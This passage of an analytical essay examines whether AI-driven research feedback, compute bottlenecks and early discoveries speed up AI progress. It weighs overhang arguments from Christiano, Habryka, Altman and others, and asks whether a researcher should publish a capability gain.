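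The revenue of leading AI companies has been growing faster, but this isn't good evidence of feedback. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total rises, even if neither company grows faster.

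Better evidence would be a rise in chip orders soon after a discovery, beyond what buyers had already planned, followed by faster growth in the world's stock of chips. Chip sales surged in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. No similar surge is visible after o1 came out in 2024.

### Better models help find the next idea

Investment can't add hardware until factories produce it, but a better model can start helping researchers as soon as it is ready. In a 2025 Forethought report on software feedback, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the hardware stayed the same.

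In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Each further doubling of efficiency takes more papers because the easy ideas have already been found. If the number of papers needed triples each time, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the number grows by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then speeds up, and in this model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

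Whether progress speeds up depends on the return to research, meaning the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Progress speeds up if this number is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and slows down if it is below 1, because improvements get harder faster than research capacity grows. Eth and Davidson collect estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for SAT solvers. They think the value for AI software as a whole is probably between 1 and 4, after allowing for improvements these measurements miss.

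All these estimates come from periods when researchers were also getting faster computers, which Eth and Davidson recognise as a serious problem. The SAT figure is an especially doubtful guide to progress on fixed hardware, because much of the benefit of new solvers appeared only on new machines.

A slow feedback loop can still produce a lot of progress. With a return of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year before slowing down.

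### Would a shortage of compute stop the feedback?

More researchers may not help much if they have to queue for machines to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states this objection with a formula economists use for two inputs that can only partly replace each other, known as a CES function (for constant elasticity of substitution):

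S = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × W^ρ]^(1/ρ)

S is the speed of software progress, K is compute, W is the amount of research labour, and a is the weight on compute, set here to one half. The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is below zero, no amount of labour can push the speed above a certain ceiling. Today's values of S, K and W are all 1.

Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that implies ρ = −0.4. If K stays at 1 while labour, W, grows without limit, W^ρ approaches zero and S approaches (½)^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Software could then never improve more than about six times as fast as today, however many brilliant AI researchers a company had. The table shows S for smaller increases in labour.

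| Research labour | Speed if ρ = −0.4 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Davidson, who wrote the note, doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, but in AI research it could change a thousandfold. These estimates also measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero.

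Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of such experiments that supply could support has fallen over the past decade, and progress in methods has not obviously slowed. Davidson also finds a ceiling below ten implausible, though this is mainly a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers. He estimated a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

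The value of ρ matters much less for the researcher's idea. Suppose AI did all the research labour, and her threefold efficiency gain tripled that labour for six months. Software would improve 1.6 times as fast if ρ were −0.4 and 1.7 times as fast if it were zero. If each year methods normally improve threefold and effective compute grows tenfold, the extra discoveries would put AI about two months ahead in either case. That lead would remain after rivals found her original idea, unless they soon made the extra discoveries too. People still do part of the work, so two months is more than she could expect today.

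### Why experimental compute might pull progress back

Whitfill and colleagues leave this feedback out. Their forecast of METR's time horizon, here written H, starts from two equations:

H = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

C is training compute, X is experimental compute and A is the efficiency of methods. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The wash-out argument relies on the second equation.

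A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the horizon's growth. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's plans, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. They found that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend.

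A one-time gain in methods doesn't change the long-run growth rate in this model. If λ and β are both 1 and experimental compute grows fourfold a year, the amount that experiments add to A doesn't depend on A's level. A lucky threefold gain when A is 1 adds 2, which becomes a smaller share of A as A grows.

| Years since the gain | A without it | A with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
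| ½ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 64 | 66 | 1.03 |

The proportional gap halves each time experimental compute doubles, which here takes six months. The lead therefore fades even though nobody else ever finds the idea. In the simplest model, such a lead was permanent. If experimental compute stopped growing, A would still be about 1.5 times as high after two years, so a lead would last longer in a hardware slowdown.

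This result depends on the assumption that a lucky idea makes all later percentage gains harder. The assumption is reasonable if researchers would otherwise have got the same threefold improvement from many smaller ideas that overlap with the lucky one. It is less reasonable for an idea that opens a new field, as the first copper-oxide superconductor did.

The return to research in Eth and Davidson's model is the same quantity as λ/β. The two models mainly differ in whether better software increases the research input. An appendix to the time-horizon paper adds human labour, with a weight of about 0.67, and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If AI did that labour instead, and tripling A tripled the labour, these numbers would give the following results for β = 1.

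| What a threefold gain in A also triples | λ/β | Growth rate of A afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 33% |
| AI labour | 0.95 | 67% |
| AI labour and the number of experiments | 0.95 | 95% |
| AI labour and the number of experiments | 1.4 | 155% |

At 100%, the lead would last without growing. A jump makes later progress faster only in the last row. With OpenAI's estimated return, even full automation and cheaper experiments reach only 0.95, which is so close to 1 that a small error in the estimate would reverse the conclusion.

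### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

By 2026, AI companies had begun to publish figures from their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

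Writing code is only part of research. METR researcher Kwa (2026) assumed that it had taken up half of researchers' time and that AI helped with nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, eight times as much code would then make a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The gain would be smaller if some of the extra code were verbose or unnecessary, and Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5. Research also needs compute, so in a model where labour has a weight of 0.55, even a 2.8-fold gain in productivity speeds up research only about 1.8-fold.

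Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead estimates researchers' speedup by working backwards from the results. METR's October assessment of Anthropic found that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. Cotra reasons that because methods are only one source of progress, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, or about ten times now that they are also using up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra's estimate is four times Kwa's, partly because models improved in the intervening months and partly because Kwa counted only help with coding.

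Cotra's calculation also shows why a single jump in productivity isn't enough to keep research going faster. Faster research uses up easy ideas faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Researchers who got a better assistant once would speed up and then gradually slow down, much as in the model driven by experimental compute. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

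*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, much of the acceleration depends on chips, which a company can't get just by having a good idea.

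Public records of software progress show much less. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the nanoGPT competition, the chess engine Stockfish and a commercial program for integer problems. None showed a clear acceleration by August 2026. Stockfish was still gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and its developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made it 0.6% faster. METR found this puzzling, given how well AI does at individual optimisation problems, and suggested that companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. That is plausible for methods of training language models, but it hardly explains the lack of acceleration in chess.

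AI labour has grown. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for each workday of human time. Experiments per researcher were at a record high, although OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

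Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated research. A company could test more directly whether better models speed up research by giving its newest model to some research teams and not others, with the same compute for each, and comparing the improvements they find. If a head start speeds up later progress, the leader's advantage over its rivals should also grow. Up to late 2025, rivals were catching up with new reasoning models in about four months, but AI was contributing much less to research then.

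### Events that nobody can undo

Some effects of a head start remain even if it leads to no extra money or research. If a company publishes a model's parameters in January and somebody discovers a dangerous ability in March, the company can't take the model back, because people can keep their copies permanently. If the idea behind the model had come in July instead, the company might have known about the danger before deciding whether to publish.

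Security flaws are another example. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that patching them had become harder than finding them. METR reports that developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 5 August, compared with six in all of 2025. If defenders get such a model six months before attackers, they can repair flaws before attackers use them. If attackers get it first, they can steal data that nobody can make secret again. Even if both sides have equally good models by the end of the year, the damage will be very different depending on who had one first.

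In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used rose 10% on the previous six months, while the number disclosed rose 45%. That is mildly encouraging, but attacks can come months or years after a disclosure.

A short head start can also raise risk substantially when safeguards arrive on a fixed date. In the earlier example, effective compute reaches 500 units late in March if the idea comes in January, and in July if it comes in July. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 500 units, adequate safeguards are ready at the start of August, and the chance of a disaster is 2% a month between those two points. The early discovery raises the total chance from 2% to about 8%, even though effective compute is the same in both cases from July onwards.

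Crossing a threshold can also change what companies do. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI used about 85% of the freed capacity for work on other models, so the restriction affected which models it trained much more than how much it trained.

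It can be hard to tell when a model has crossed such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Showing that a head start mattered in this way requires the date of a particular release, attack or policy decision, and good reason to think it would have come later, or not at all, without the early discovery. A graph of capabilities isn't enough, because it could look the same whether or not the discovery affected that event.

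## Is it safer to use up an overhang early or to leave it?

If a discovery can bring AI to a dangerous level before safeguards are ready, whoever makes it has a reason to keep it secret. Some safety researchers have argued for disclosing it instead, because someone else will probably find the idea anyway and its effects may be more sudden if that happens later. The most detailed version of this dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

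In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to write answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as safety research, because more ambitious ways of supervising AI would also have to learn from expensive human judgements. But RLHF also made models more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

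### Christiano's case for going ahead

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, answered critics who thought RLHF research had done more harm than good. He thought it had sped up AI very little, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their business.

Christiano's overhang argument applies even if RLHF did matter. He argued that if researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. This "overhang" is mainly a gap between what AI can do and what people believe it can do, which is different from a compute overhang. Similarly, he would rather the training run that produces transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because companies that have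 held back their spending can increase it very quickly later.

He also expected most useful safety research to happen once people have nearly dangerous systems, because only those systems would show problems such as deception in a realistic form. He therefore considered extra time in 2019 less valuable than extra time later. He thought these effects together would "claw back most of the benefits" of avoiding RLHF to slow AI down.

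*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, separates the claim that a pause does net harm because of an overhang from the claim that a pause merely helps less than it seems to. Christiano makes the weaker claim, since he says the overhang would cancel "most" of the benefit of a delay, not all of it. If avoiding RLHF had delayed advanced AI by ten days, and the overhang cancelled 80% of the benefit, the delay would still have been worth as much as two days without an overhang. The case for developing RLHF therefore also depends on its direct benefits to safety research.

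In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

He was more critical of the benefits. In mid-2017 he and a colleague had tried a prototype with LSTM language models, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had expected the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. The criticism he found most compelling was that safety researchers could have waited until others developed RLHF. This is the wash-out argument applied to safety research, because an idea developed before suitable models exist can't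 do much for safety either.

### When is closing a gap clearly good?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that there is no clear line between closing a gap and discovering new capabilities. Rohin Shah answered in the comments that Christiano had never denied this and had only pointed out one good effect of new capabilities.

Conjecture's other objections are stronger. Nobody has a theory of which abilities are safe in which models, so a technique that is harmless in GPT-3 may be dangerous in GPT-4. Any group can also push AI forward without asking the others. Suppose ten groups know about an idea that would be better kept private, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly deciding to release it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 65%.

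Leo Gao considered closing a gap obviously good only when, as in the button thought experiment, someone would almost certainly close it anyway and closing it early would bring no extra investment or insight. Shah replied that hardly any decision is that clear. Having less time for safety research is a drawback, but people often accept drawbacks for a larger benefit. Gao then made the weaker claim that the benefit of closing a gap is usually much smaller than the harm from the lost time, though neither of them estimated the benefit.

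The simplest model of a head start partly supports Gao, because in that model the jump is threefold whether the idea comes in January or in July. Waiting makes the change more abrupt only if something builds up in the meantime. The method's gain may grow with compute, as the transformer's did. Unused ideas may also accumulate, and applying five 20% improvements at once gives a 2.5-fold jump. Or public opinion may fall further behind the technology, which was Christiano's main concern.

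### How much time did ChatGPT cost?

In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, couldn't understand how anyone could call RLHF unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. He said no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF training, except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

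Christiano thought that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that many other things had affected investment, such as the transformer and Google's decisions. If each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would be far larger than the variation to be explained.

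Habryka then explained his figure of $10 billion. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. He guessed that the total could easily have been 50% higher or lower, and that about half of this variation depended on how well products did. On these estimates, product performance accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT needed to be responsible for only 8% to 20% of that. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly, and was happy to accept an extra $10 billion as a rise of only 2% to 5%.

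Christiano and Habryka mostly agreed about investment but still disagreed about how much sooner advanced AI would arrive. Christiano estimated that a 2% to 5% rise in investment would bring it one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He estimated the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated it at 8 to 16 weeks.

Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from Habryka's assumption that this money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher still because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense. He called his multiplier a guess with huge uncertainty,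 and Christiano said he hadn't thought much about his own figure.

GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on investors without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT moved their money forward by at most 15 weeks. In the simplest model, advanced AI will therefore arrive at most 15 weeks sooner, and probably much less. For the top of Habryka's range to be right, ChatGPT must have attracted investment that wouldn't otherwise have come, or started a race that permanently sped up progress. Both are possible, but the amount invested isn't enough to show that either happened.

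These estimates are also for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. The best comparison available at the time was between two OpenAI models from 2022: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest.

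Habryka saw better evidence a few weeks later in Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot apparently trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. Another participant replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF didn't. One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones. If so, RLHF could matter a lot to a company that fears embarrassment, even though it hardly raises test scores.

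### Altman's argument for moving early

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a broader case for moving early. His *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. If companies release a series of increasingly powerful systems, the public can get used to them and governments can write rules while mistakes still do fairly little harm.

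Altman also thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He expected that if it came early, companies could coordinate more easily and there would be less surplus hardware to make its progress sudden.

Readers in a LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, disagreed about what Altman meant by "overhang". One thought that an early AGI would leave a large overhang because companies could still spend much more. Another thought Altman was comparing steady work with a long delay. In that comparison, after ten years without progress on AGI, computers might be so good that the first system could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. "Overhang" then has its older meaning of room to run many copies of a system. If the stock of AI hardware grows 3.3-fold a year, delaying the same system by two years would let the world run about eleven times as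 many copies of it on the first day.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) reply that starting early wouldn't prevent a sudden change. Intelligence may have thresholds. It evolved gradually from chimpanzee level to human level, but still much too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needs much of the world's hardware might be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards, there could be a thousand smarter AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people.

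This reply works because hardware can be fully occupied and still badly used. Altman's plan would reduce surplus hardware, but not a compute overhang. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body uses about 100 watts. xAI's Colossus needs around 300 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which is as much as three million human bodies. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, though this comparison doesn't show how quickly an AI could find the savings. OpenAI later said it didn't expect sudden phase changes in AI progress. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* disputes that assumption.

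Yudkowsky and Soares add that training a model takes so much hardware that the same hardware can then run many copies of it. By the earlier estimate, a cluster like Colossus 1 could run between 40,000 and two million copies of a leading model. A company that reached AGI sooner could still run many copies, but it would have less additional hardware to rent.

Altman's later behaviour didn't fit his argument well. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticised him for trying to expand chip production after warning about surplus hardware, and its author later added on LessWrong that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. The argument depends on hardware being scarce, and OpenAI was helping to make it plentiful, though Altman's inconsistency doesn't prove the argument wrong. Very large data centres take years to build, and Epoch AI gives a lead time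 of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion. If companies slow their research without slowing construction, they will create the surplus that Altman warned about.

The claim about coordination also looks less plausible now. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and that OpenAI had made coordination harder by moving early.

### Arguments for slowing down in 2026

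By September 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He compared testing the weak models of that time for dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

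Christiano had also assumed that safety research is most useful once the systems worth studying exist. That was a reason to go ahead in 2018, when losing a week meant losing little safety research. Those systems have arrived by 2026, so the assumption is now a reason to delay, and a discovery that brings AI forward by a month does more harm than it would have done in 2018.

Altman replied that he agreed the frontier needed to be paced (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He thought the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was the need to build defences (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). This differs from Altman's 2023 argument for speed, and it depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from better models. Nvidia's chief executive still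 opposed any slowdown and told developers to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) uses "overhang" for problems that AI companies face because their models improve so fast, including a "capability overhang". Thompson argues that slower progress would reduce these overhangs, so pacing the frontier would also be in the companies' commercial interest. This is compatible with Christiano's view that holding back would widen the gap between AI's abilities and people's beliefs, because Christiano was worried about people not knowing what AI can already do. That gap can shrink if companies slow the arrival of new abilities and are open about the existing ones.

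So far the proposed delays are short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve future ones. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The world's AI hardware usually grows by about 15% in six weeks, so the resulting surplus is small.

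The benefit is small too. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach extreme capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, about as much time as Habryka thought was lost because of ChatGPT's release.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Over that time, a hardware surplus would become a serious problem unless the agreement also limited chips. As AI Impacts has pointed out, it would then matter a lot whether governments lifted the limits gradually or all at once.

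### Should the researcher publish?

Suppose the researcher with the threefold improvement is free to publish it in January or keep it to herself. These facts would affect her decision:

| What she needs to know | Favours publishing | Favours waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Who else might find it? | Several laboratories are close | Nobody else is looking |
| Does the gain change with compute? | It grows, so a late discovery brings a larger jump | It is constant or shrinks |
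| Which hardware can use it? | Only chips that arrive later, which leaves time to prepare | Most installed chips, within weeks |
| How would investors and rivals react? | They already expect this much progress | They would spend more or join the race |
| Does it lead to other ideas? | It is a single improvement | It opens a new field |
| How close is a dangerous ability? | Far beyond the levels it brings forward | Within reach of the jump |
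| Do safety researchers need it? | They can't do important work without it | It mainly makes models more capable |

The likely date of rediscovery matters most. If a rival will find the idea within weeks, publishing it does little harm but also does little to prevent a later shock. If nobody else will ever find it, there is no later shock to prevent, and publishing brings AI forward by 5.7 months in the worked example. The argument for using up the overhang early is strongest when somebody will probably find the idea several years later, with far more hardware available, but publishing now also gives the world the resulting abilities several years early.

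RLHF did fairly well by these criteria when Christiano worked on it, because safety researchers had a real use for it, others would probably have developed it anyway, and dangerous abilities were far away. His case was weaker on how investors would react, since ChatGPT attracted much more attention than he had expected. A general efficiency gain in late 2026 would do much worse. It would apply to chips already installed and do little specifically for safety, and dangerous abilities are much closer. Unless rivals were about to find it anyway, the researcher would have good reason to wait.

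She could still warn people about what is coming without publishing the method. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, and she could show such evaluators what the method does. A public demonstration would be riskier even if she kept the details secret, because rivals who know that something works can look for it with more confidence, as they did after o1. If she waits, she can still publish in March if new evidence favours it, but she can't withdraw a method she published in January.
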